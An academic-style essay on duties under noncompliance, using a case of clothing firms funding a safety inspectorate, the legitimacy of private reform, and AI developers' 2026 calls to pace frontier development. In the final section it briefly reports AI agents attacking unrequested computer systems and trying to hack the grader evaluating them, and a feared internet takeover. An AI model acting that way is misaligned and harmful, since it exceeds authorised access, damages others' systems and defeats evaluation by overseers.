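Anja Karnein, who also defends a duty to take up the slack, separates what the six firms owe the workers from what the four owe the six. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees with her that the unfairness is grounds for complaint against those who refused, not a reason to reject the duty to help. He calls their conduct "burden dumping" and thinks it wrongs both the victims and those who take up the slack. If the six firms pay 16.7 units each, together they pay 40 more than their fair shares. The other four should have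 paid those 40 units, so the six could fairly claim 10 from each of them.

In practice, the people who refused may never pay. Finley mentions a boat carrying about 500 migrants that sank near the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than 300 people. The Italian navy began a search and rescue programme, which is credited with saving some 200,000 lives in the year it ran. Italy then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. The EU's border agency replaced the programme with one that critics say concentrated on border control, and thousands of people a year continued to die or disappear at sea.

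Horton (2011) takes the most defensible position in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, treating the unfairness of having to do someone else's share as a matter of degree. He imagines two passers-by, Jane and John, who could each easily save one of two drowning children. Jane saves one and John refuses to help. Murphy holds that Jane need not save the second child, which Horton finds highly counter-intuitive. Horton agrees that it's unfair to ask Jane to do John's part, but he considers her objection on that ground weak because the extra burden is small and a life is at stake. The objection could be decisive if the extra burden were very large.

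Murphy denies that the demand is unfair in the ordinary sense, since everyone faces the same demand. Horton compares it to that of a prison warden who promises a prisoner extra rations for a month's extra work, then demands a second month. A warden who did this to every prisoner would still be treating each of them unfairly.

On Horton's approach, having to pay 3.3 extra units gives a firm only a weak objection to funding twenty more inspectors. A single firm that had to pay all 100 units would have a much stronger objection. But Horton doesn't say exactly how to weigh fairness against need, so careful people will disagree about some amounts in between.

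### When less than 80 units achieves nothing

Now suppose that parliament will create the inspectorate only if the firms pay in at least 80 units. If the six firms each pay their fair share of 10, they raise only 60 units and the country gets no inspectors. To reach 80, each must pay about 13.3. If the total falls short, paying 10 is worse than paying nothing, because a firm that pays nothing can spend the money on gloves.

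The threshold makes the dispute about fairness matter much more. When every unit counted, the country lost forty of its hundred inspectors under Murphy's limit. Now it loses the whole inspectorate so that each firm can save 3.3 units. Horton's approach gives a clear answer here, because the workers lose far more than before while the extra contribution from each firm is the same.

Thresholds can also release agents from their duties. Valentini describes John, a shopkeeper who would have to postpone refurbishing his shop to support a political reform. The reform needs a critical mass of supporters, and he can be virtually certain that too few people will join. She concludes that justice does not require him to waste his money. She admits the unwelcome implication that justice demands less of people as noncompliance gets worse. But John is then better off than if he had supported the reform,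 so beneficence may require him to give more to a charity such as Oxfam.

Finley reports the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's worry that people will hold back if they expect others to cover for them. In the threshold case, a limit on what each firm must pay can reduce that temptation. Without a limit, one of the six firms could drop out, knowing that the other five would pay 16 units each and the inspectorate would still open. With a limit of 15, the other five would raise at most 75, so any firm that dropped out would stop the inspectorate from opening. But one more refusal or bankruptcy would then end the effort.

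### Caney's six responses

The six firms don't have to choose between paying more and accepting the loss. Caney starts from the point that a fair division of duties protects the victims fully and asks each agent to do no more than its share. If some agents default, either the victims get less or someone else bears more. His six possible responses are:

1. **Lower the target.** The six firms pay for sixty inspectors and accept that some mills will stay dangerous.
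2. **Reallocate the work.** They pay more than their fair shares. Caney's illustration is marking a colleague's exam scripts, which is where Stemplowska doubts that there is a duty.
3. **Accept harm to third parties.** A country short of clean energy might build a hydroelectric dam that displaces indigenous people, though it would normally be wrong to do so.
4. **Let the victims put burdens on those who refuse.** Dye workers might block the four firms' lorries, for example, even if this would be wrong had the firms paid.
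5. **Compromise other moral ideals.** A dam might harm no people but flood a place of great natural value.
6. **Change the incentives.** The six firms could press for a levy that makes all ten pay.

A levy is attractive because it would restore the fair shares. Suppose the campaign for it would cost the six firms 12 units and have a 50% chance of making the other four pay their 40. The expected gain is 20 units, whereas spending the 12 directly would pay for only twelve inspectors. The campaign is the better use of the money as long as its chance of success is above 30%. But if no inspectors can be hired for a total below 80 units and the firms have time for only one attempt, they should probably pay the missing 20 units themselves. They would then get eighty inspectors for certain instead of an even chance of a hundred or none.

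Caney gives two reasons why the right response varies from one agent to another. The first is that agents differ in how much they have compared with what they are entitled to. Someone with more than a fair share should act first, then someone with slightly less, and it may be unfair to ask anything of someone who has far less. So we can expect more of Germany than of Bangladesh.

The other reason is that agents have different opportunities, some of them brief. The owner of a power station that is about to close can replace it with something cleaner. Caney also looks for people who can act on a particular problem, such as fossil fuel subsidies. Governments spent $548 billion on these subsidies in 2013, and only 8% of such spending reaches the poorest fifth of the population. Economists can publicise the harm, citizens can press political parties, and left-wing critics can join forces with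 libertarians who distrust all subsidies.

### Is a duty that varies indeterminate?

Caney concludes that there is "no such thing as the right response" to noncompliance. This need not make the capacity principle indeterminate, because a duty can vary from one agent to another and still be exact for each. An income tax, for example, gives people different but exact bills. A rule could likewise require a prosperous firm to pay 13.3 units and a nearly bankrupt one only to sign a petition for the levy.

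A better test is to describe one agent's circumstances in full and see whether informed people still disagree about what it must do. If every unit pays for an inspector, hardly anyone would let a prosperous firm pay nothing. But two people who know everything about the firm might disagree about whether it must pay 10 units or 16.7, because one gives more weight to fairness between firms and the other to the workers' safety. Caney's approach therefore gives an agent a determinate duty only once the agent has chosen a normative theory.

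People also disagree about what counts as a fair share. Miller would equalise the sacrifice among countries that aren't poor, so a country that can cut its emissions cheaply must cut them more. Others would assign shares by wealth or past emissions. Stemplowska points out that we can often identify a breach without knowing exactly what a state's share is, because we can be certain that the state is doing less than its share on any reasonable definition.

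### "I will if you will"

When an effort needs a minimum number of contributors, an agent has good reason to make its contribution conditional on others contributing. A firm could promise to pay 13.3 units if at least five others do the same. It would lose nothing if they refused, and the promise would give them more reason to join. The first version of the Bangladesh safety agreement, which needed four signatories, worked similarly.

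Contributing only if others do is harder to justify when each unit pays for an inspector, because the firm's 10 units do the same good whether or not anyone else pays. Competition can change this. If the firm has to raise its prices and loses customers to the four firms that refused, contributing 10 units might cost it 14 in total, and some of the lost orders might go to more dangerous mills.

Miller thinks each country must do its full share under a fair agreement even if others don't, but he accepts some conditional tactics. A country may threaten to stay out, as a bluff, to get others to join. It may also cut its emissions partway, wait for another country to do the same, and then cut further. If either tactic fails, it must still do its full share.

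Miller applies this to the climate negotiations of 2008. The United States said it would accept a binding agreement only if China and India did. Miller considers this condition indefensible for a rich country unless it was a tactic. China wanted developed countries to cut their own emissions first and to transfer technology. He thinks China could reasonably make its compliance depend on the technology, because it might need that help to cut emissions without abandoning its fight against poverty.

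Conditional promises are easy to abuse. If all ten firms say that they will pay when the others do, nobody pays, and each can truthfully say that nobody else is paying. Goodin, in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012), argues that other people's unwillingness excuses an agent only when it would actually do its part if they did theirs, so people who are all unwilling can't excuse one another. Woodard, in *Group-Based Reasons for Action* (2003), goes further, arguing that an agent sometimes has a reason to play its part in a group action even if the others won't. Such a reason would seldom justify paying 13.3 units into a fund that will never reach 80, but it might justify a smaller step, such as signalling willingness to pay.

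Goodin's test is hard to apply because it depends on what a firm would do in a situation that hasn't arisen, but the terms of the firm's promise are some evidence. Outsiders can check a promise such as "We will pay 13.3 units by 1 March if five others do", but not one such as "We will pay when the industry is ready". "We will pay if all nine others do" is a refusal in practice, because four firms have already said no and six would be enough. People can judge an AI developer's promises by their terms in the same way, including those that Anthropic has changed from unilateral to conditional.

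Even six sincere firms can fail to act if each insists on paying last. They could solve this with a fund that collects pledges and takes no money until the pledges reach 80 units. A firm that could afford 13.3 units but refused to pledge them to such a fund could no longer blame the other five for its own failure to contribute.

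## Checking that the agent may act

Suppose the six clothing companies raise the 80 units and parliament is ready to create the inspectorate. The companies then set three conditions: they will appoint the chief inspector, they will read every report a month before the public does, and inspectors will start with the mills that supply their competitors. The inspectorate might still prevent hundreds of burns, but nobody in the country has agreed to let six foreign companies decide how the country enforces its laws.

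The companies have the power to set these conditions and might use it well, but they lack legitimacy, the moral standing to exercise power over others. A stranger who walks into a school likewise has no right to teach a class, even if her lesson is excellent.

### What, how and who

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) separates three questions about power: what people use it for, how they use it, and who uses it. He writes about the power that companies and governments exercise through AI systems, but the questions apply to other kinds of power too.

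The "what" standard requires justified ends, such as safer work. Estimates of efficacy and rankings of reforms address only this standard. The "how" standard requires proper procedure. People who govern others should treat like cases alike, explain their decisions, let those affected contest them, and face review and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct. Inspectors who visit competitors' mills first without a safety reason don't treat like cases alike. The "who" standard requires the right people to be in charge. Lazar argues that the more important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from them.

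Having good ends doesn't satisfy the other two standards. Workers whose safety depends on six companies' goodwill are less free, because the companies could change their minds. Even if the companies treat them kindly, the workers are not the companies' equals, and the country's citizens have lost some of their ability to shape their society together.

Lazar's example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps could record close contacts whom a patient had forgotten or never known. The apps seemed likely to work best alongside manual tracing by health officials, but combining the two could create a central database of who had met whom. The apps needed a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple, and the two companies chose a decentralised one that could not support manual tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they balanced privacy and health correctly. He objects that the decision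 belonged to the public health authorities of liberal democracies. A defender could reply that companies may design their own products, and that some governments would have misused the database. This is a fair defence of the companies' aims, but it doesn't justify letting two companies decide for every country at once.

Lazar adds that the "how" and "who" standards matter most when the stakes are high and the agent is governing others. A company needs someone's authority to choose a country's inspectors, but hardly needs it to buy gloves for one mill. He also accepts that a good enough end might override objections based on these standards without removing them. For example, anyone may break down a door to free workers locked in a burning kiln.

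### Friedman's unelected civil servants

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) made the best-known case against managers pursuing social goals. He argues that a manager is an employee of the company's owners, who usually want to make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom. On his view, a manager who spends more on a social goal than these require is spending other people's money, through lower dividends, higher prices or lower wages. In effect, he is taxing them and deciding how to use the proceeds. Elections, legislatures and courts control how governments tax and spend, but a manager who does the same acts as a civil servant whom no voter chose.

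Friedman also doubts that the manager would know what to do. Running a company well does not make anyone an expert on inflation, for example, and the manager has no way to determine his "appropriate share" of the cost. Friedman argues that people who say the problems are too urgent for politics have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get their way by "undemocratic procedures" instead.

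The objection is strongest against a manager who acts without the owners' approval. Friedman makes an exception for individual proprietors, who are spending their own money. They may impose costs on customers and workers, but he thinks these will be minor because a proprietor is unlikely to have monopoly power. The founder of a dominant company might be spending their own money but have enough monopoly power that the costs to others are not minor.

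Friedman has no such objection to reforms that raise profits. He accepts that a large employer in a small town might improve the local government to attract better staff, and objects only to calling this social responsibility. By that standard, the clothing company may press for inspectors if fewer injuries would raise its profits, but not if they would lower them. Yet the people living under the resulting law have no more say over it when the lobbying is profitable than when it isn't. If the objection is about democracy, it should apply to profitable lobbying too.

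### Heath's limits on lobbying

The philosopher Joseph Heath is stricter about profitable lobbying. His market failures approach starts from a theorem that perfectly competitive markets are efficient even if everyone in them is self-interested. Managers may therefore seek profit, but not by exploiting flaws in real markets, such as customers' ignorance or the freedom to pollute without paying. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* lists the resulting rules, three of which apply to politics: companies should not create barriers that keep out competitors, oppose regulation that corrects market imperfections, or seek tariffs and other protection.

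These rules forbid the clothing company to lobby against an inspectorate that would correct a market failure, but they don't require it to campaign for one, because its managers' goal is still profit. This division of labour is appealing because it leaves the choice between winners and losers to politics, but it also leaves serious harms to politics. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, imagine a grower of red apples who starves when customers switch to blue ones, although the market is perfectly competitive and nobody has broken Heath's rules.

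But managers can't leave every such choice to politics. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, gives the example of a fizzy drinks company with the power to set its own prices. High prices suit customers who regret drinking so much, and low prices suit the rest. Both outcomes can be efficient, so Heath's theory doesn't settle which customers should come first, but the company still has to set a price.

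Bennett proposes that managers look for democratic guidance. They should follow the spirit of the law where a relevant law exists, and otherwise listen to public debate, which covers individual companies in more detail than the law does but never ends in a vote. He describes a campaign by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières over the pneumonia vaccine, which only Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline made. Jordan, which had taken in about two million Syrian refugees, was too rich to qualify for the subsidised price but couldn't afford to vaccinate every child. After the campaign began in 2015, the companies agreed to sell the vaccine to humanitarian organisations at the lowest global price.

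Bennett admits that this looks more like giving in to pressure than welcoming advice. He accepts that when the public is divided, managers must use their own judgement, though the debate will at least have ruled out some options. A price is easier to leave to public debate than a law, because the company can change the price again next month.

### The democratic objection to philanthropy

The political theorist Rob Reich explains in Boston Review why large charitable foundations raise the same problem, even though they give away their own money and want nothing in return. Voters can remove a politician and customers can desert a company, but nobody has similar power over a foundation. American foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year and file a tax form with some basic data. They can last forever, and they don't have to explain their strategy or publish any evaluation of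 their grants.

Taxpayers also support them through tax subsidies for charitable giving, which Reich reports cost the US Treasury an estimated $53.7 billion in 2011. But he argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that big philanthropy would be an exercise of power even without the tax advantages. Emma Saunders-Hastings similarly argues in *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) that elite influence can be undemocratic even if the motive is public-spirited and none of the money goes to politicians.

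Reich nevertheless defends foundations. Because they don't need votes or customers, they can pay for things that most people don't want, and for experiments that take longer than an election cycle. He thinks the argument from experiments is stronger. Foundations helped start public libraries and the American 911 emergency system, which governments then took over. On this model, a private agent tries something and a public one decides whether to adopt it. The clothing company could similarly pay for a trial of inspections in one district, publish the results, and leave parliament to decide whether to extend them to other districts.

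Even a successful trial can do harm outside its own area. Saunders-Hastings and Reich, in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, discuss an HIV programme that the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000. By 2005, deaths from AIDS had fallen significantly, but deaths in pregnancy and among children had risen. Critics suspected that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from primary care. Some also complained that the foundation had shut Botswana's elected officials out of decisions. In its defence, the foundation said that governments should not come to depend on its money.

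Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the people affected should have had real influence, even if the programme did far more good than harm. One reason is that the world's political institutions give the citizens of Botswana too little say, so private actors can't use those institutions as an excuse. The other is that it is disrespectful to act in people's name while excluding them. They compare this to rich parents who release money to their adult children in stages, each with its own conditions. The children are better off and have agreed to the terms, but the arrangement still treats them as unable to run their own lives.

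They don't conclude that anyone should have stopped the programme. Botswana's elected government had accepted the terms, and they think it would have been outrageous for the United States to block the aid. Their remedies include giving through elected governments, putting members of the community on foundations' boards, and attaching fewer conditions. The six clothing companies could adopt all three.

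### Foreign interference and regulatory capture

A foreign company also faces the objection that the country's laws are none of its business. Hsieh takes up this objection in *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?*, and two features of his argument help to answer it. First, the duty is to avoid harm, so a company that helps to build an inspectorate is partly putting a check on itself. Second, Hsieh takes from Rawls the goal of "well-ordered" institutions, which in Rawls's theory need not be liberal or Western, so the company is not entitled to copy its home country's laws.

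These points are a better answer to the charge in the case of the dye mill than in the case of the kilns, where the company does no harm. They also don't justify every method, since a company with a good reason to want inspectors is still not permitted to bribe a minister to get them.

The company, whether foreign or local, may also choose reforms that suit itself. In regulatory capture, an industry gets the regulator or the rules to serve it instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is what normally happens, because companies have much more at stake in their industry's rules than any member of the public does.

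Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. Suppose the six companies persuade the ministry to require a safety officer, at $60,000 a year, in every dye mill. The officer would cost $10 a tonne at a mill that dyes 6,000 tonnes of cloth a year and $200 a tonne at one that dyes 300. If the smaller mill was making a profit of $80 a tonne, it would close. If the six buy from large mills and their competitors buy from small ones, the rule would help the six win customers, even if it also prevented burns. A rule requiring gloves for every dyer would cost about the same per tonne at both mills.

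Heath's rules give reasons both for and against the safety officers' actions here, which may correct a market imperfection and also keep out competitors. The companies might also be sincere. If their staff study only reforms that the companies could accept, the staff will honestly conclude that the best reform is one of those.

### Three replies

Defenders of private reform can reply that staying out of politics also shapes institutions. Lazar makes a similar point about online platforms during the pandemic, which had no neutral option because they had to put some health information first. The clothing company is only partly in that position. Because it pays a tenth of the country's taxes, ministers may take its silence to mean that it is content with nine inspectors. But it can tell them that it would accept stricter enforcement and then leave the decision to them. The reply therefore shows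 that staying silent needs a justification too, but it doesn't justify the three conditions.

The existing institutions may also be illegitimate. When Friedman tells reformers to persuade a majority, he assumes that the majority can vote. Under apartheid it could not, so an American company that worked against the system was not evading a democratic decision. Bennett reports that the business ethicist Abraham Singer thinks companies should try to make up for it when states fail to provide justice. But if Saunders-Hastings and Reich are right, unjust institutions also increase what the company owes to the people affected. A company in apartheid South Africa had more reason to oppose the government than it would have had in a democracy, but the government's lack of legitimacy did not make the company legitimate. The company also had more reason to ask black workers and their unions what it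 should demand.

The most promising reply is that some reforms reduce the reformer's own power. HistPhil's *Political Scientists and Philanthropy* (2017) suggests that donors could help excluded people take part in public life instead of promoting their own ideas, though it cautions about the recent elections of populist leaders. The six companies could drop their conditions, pay into a public fund, and support a levy that would replace their donations after two years. They would then have no more say over the inspectors than other taxpayers. They would still have used their power once to make this change, and donors who help excluded people take part still choose whom to help. But the citizens could correct a mistake without the companies' permission.

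### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests for an agent that wants to change a law or institution:

1. **Disclosure.** Has the agent published what it is asking for, any rules it has drafted, what it is spending and what it stands to gain? It may withhold some details, such as the names of kiln workers who gave evidence against their foremen.
2. **Openness to challenge.** Can the people affected object to someone who has the power to change or stop the reform? Lazar considers consultation insufficient if the company still makes the final decision. Secretly funding a group that poses as a grassroots movement, as Bennett says businesses have often done, fails this test because it corrupts the debate in which people would object.
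3. **Reversibility.** Could a later government undo the reform at a reasonable cost? A law that parliament must review after three years passes. A 25-year contract under which the country must compensate the companies for any change in its labour law does not. This test matters less for protections that no government should remove, such as a ban on locking workers in.
4. **Consistency.** Do the agent's lobbyists, and the trade associations it pays for, ask for the same things in private as the agent does in public?
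5. **Self-application.** Would the reform bind the agent on the same terms as its competitors, and at a comparable cost? The safety officer rule passes the first half of this test and fails the second.

The first two tests apply Lazar's "how" standard. Reversibility limits the damage when an agent fails the "who" standard, because people who never authorised a change can at least reverse it. Consistency and self-application guard against capture. Opponents of the inspectorate must also meet the tests, because otherwise the tests would favour whoever benefits from the present arrangement.

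Some ways of seeking a reform pass more easily than others:

| Act | Who still makes the decision | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing accident records | Everyone who reads them | Leaving out the company's own suppliers |
| Testifying in public to a parliamentary committee | Parliament | Lobbying for something else in private |
| Paying for an advertising campaign | Voters, who mostly hear one side | Opponents who can't afford to reply |
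| Giving money to candidates | Politicians who may want more of it | Hidden terms, and no chance for others to challenge them |
| Drafting rules that competitors must follow | The ministry, if it has staff who can check the draft | Rules that cost competitors more |
| Threatening to close factories | In practice, the company | No real chance to refuse |

Testimony and published evidence are easier to justify because they give other people reasons and leave them free to disagree. Anyone can check the accident records, and a rival can testify in response. Campaign spending works partly through volume, so a wealthy company can drown out its critics without saying anything false. Drafting rules for competitors is riskier still, although a ministry with nine inspectors may need an industry's technical help. The company can reduce the risk by publishing its draft and paying for the unions and small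 mills to hire experts they choose.

The acts that pass the tests most easily may also be the least effective. Suppose testimony improves the inspectorate's chances by 5% and a threat to close factories improves them by 40%. An agent that considered only effectiveness would make the threat, but the tests give it a strong reason not to. Its duty then covers only what it can achieve by acceptable means, which may be much less than its wealth suggests.

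### Whether the tests make the duty more definite

The tests mostly rule out options. They don't determine whether the clothing company should support the safety engineers or the compensation scheme, since it could promote either one openly and on equal terms. They also don't determine whether it must pay 10 units or 16.7. The tests can also conflict. A levy that parliament can easily repeal does well on reversibility, but the companies could get it repealed as soon as the inspectors became inconvenient. People who agree on the facts may weigh the tests differently.

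Ruling out unacceptable methods can still be enough to settle what the company must do. If it has a duty to get the inspectorate and could do so only by testifying, bribing a minister or threatening to leave, it must testify, because the other two methods are unacceptable. If no effective method is acceptable, the company has no duty to bring about the change itself, though it may still have to offer its evidence to those with the authority to act.

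The tests also create some definite duties for any company that takes part in politics, whether or not it has a duty to seek reform. It must publish its requests to ministers, and it may not pay a trade association to oppose a law it claims to support. An auditor could check both by comparing the company's speeches with its lobbying records and membership payments, without deciding which reform would be best.

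## Must an AI developer slow down?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies,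 including Anthropic.

### Power and connection

A developer that believes this meets most of the tests for a duty more easily than the clothing company did. It builds the models, earns money from them and decides how to train them, so it has several of Miller's ties. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that causes a violation must stop or prevent it, even if it has no leverage over anyone else. People who think the danger is exaggerated will doubt that there is a duty, but Anthropic can't use their doubts as an excuse for not slowing down.

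However, the developer may have two duties with different grounds. The first concerns its own models. If Anthropic's next model would probably attack other people's computers, the duty not to cause harm requires Anthropic to hold it back, even if Anthropic has little influence over OpenAI. The second concerns the pace of the whole industry, a social condition that also depends on rivals, investors and governments. Whether the developer has a duty to change that pace depends on what one company can achieve.

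How much a company must give up depends on the ground of its duty, since on Wood's account only the duty not to cause harm can require a company to close. Much of the argument about slowing down comes from this difference in grounds. Critics who want Anthropic to stop see it as a source of the danger, while Anthropic mostly reasons as a careful company with some influence over a dangerous race.

Companies can slow their own work. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. The effect of one company's slowdown on the others is less clear.

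### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI, that the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones.

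On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3, which separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. But it only recommends that developers of more dangerous models have security strong enough to stop governments from stealing them.

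Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for a single company to achieve.

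Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund say Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals had none. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny. But the old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

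They are probably right about what Anthropic should publish, but this doesn't settle whether it has a duty to pause. A borrower who admits that he won't repay a loan still owes the money, even though he is more honest than one who pretends that he will.

Version 3 contains two promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Amodei's description of the summer of 2026 sounds close to the second test, although it isn't a formal finding under the policy.

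- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are safe.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

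Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are equally advanced, and one competitor is careless. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second doesn't apply because a competitor is careless. The policy therefore promises no delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is when many people would most want one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but an outsider could never show that it had failed to do so.

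### The calls to slow down

That summer, people in the industry began asking for a way to slow down together. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, said it expected the company to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

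The statement asks for the option to slow down, not for a slowdown. The reason given is that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Amodei's September essay went further and proposed a three-step plan. First, developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check how a company trains its models but doesn't slow the training.

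Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay or its general direction, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman promised access for evaluators. He said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, people would know this was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

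Other critics also suspected self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve its lead. But it also gives up the most by slowing down, so its lead doesn't show whether the proposal is sincere. The length of any delay it accepts even if its competitors don't is better evidence.

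### What had happened by December

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reports that evaluators had started work inside Anthropic, that a White House accord recommended similar measures across the industry, and that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

He also announced Anthropic's first delays. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. No particular incident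 prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable.

Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and by then OpenAI had moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases didn't break the September promises, since Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. It would have been hard for any release to break them, because nobody had promised a particular rate. "Slow the pace" is indeterminate in the same way as "do something about low pay", while the six-week delay and the 14-day wait are much more definite.

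Whether six weeks is a long time depends on how fast AI is improving. Felstead cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the tasks get about a quarter longer in six weeks. Felstead was writing in June. If progress has sped up since then as much as Amodei says, the delay may postpone more progress than this, but it still gives safety researchers only six more weeks to work.

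The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that people have six more generations of models before they lose control of AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that loss by 84 days, even if nothing improved during them. Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every developer. On Häggström's assumptions, six such waits would delay the loss of control by 360 to 540 days.

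Amodei wrote in his September essay that even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The legal wait would provide roughly a year, but the voluntary one would provide less than three months. Six generations is only a guess, and the wait restricts one use of a new model, not all research. Still, Anthropic's unilateral steps are much smaller than the slowdown its chief executive thinks would make a large difference.

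### A game with two companies

Amodei's reason for not doing more alone is that rivals might not follow. A simple invented game shows when that is a good reason from a company's own point of view. Two equally strong developers each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoff to the company that is deciding:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
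|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both slow down. A company that slows alone loses its customers and gets nothing. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows, the expected payoffs are:

> Slowing: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
>
> Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Slowing has at least as high an expected payoff as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* is at least two thirds. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to slow will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both slow. If the rival reasons the same way, both race, and each gets 2 instead of 4.

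In this game, the only obstacle is a lack of trust. Evaluators raise *p* if they can confirm that the rival has slowed. A company can also safely slow down first if its rival can see it do so, because the rival then gets 4 by slowing and only 3 by racing.

Now suppose that the payoff from racing alone is 5, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market. The expected payoff from racing becomes 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. This is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*, so racing is always better than slowing. Evaluators no longer help, because even a company certain that its rival had slowed would gain by racing. Somebody has to change the payoffs. If a law imposed a 3-point fine for racing, racing would yield 2 against a rival that slowed and −1 against one that raced, and slowing would always be better.

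Nobody knows which game the real developers are in. The September endorsements fit the first game, but they also fit the second, where a company would gain by persuading its rival to slow down. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is slightly better evidence that a rival will follow an example, although letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

There is also some evidence about the cost of slowing alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its November measures. If the payoff from slowing alone were 1 instead of 0, the probability at which slowing becomes worthwhile in the first game would fall from two thirds to one half. One morning's trading after a six-week delay is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay, but it gives Anthropic less reason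 to claim that a few more weeks would be too costly.

### Value to the world

A company's payoffs help to predict what it will do, but it can profit from a race that endangers everyone else. To work out what it ought to do, we therefore need to replace its payoffs with the effects on the world.

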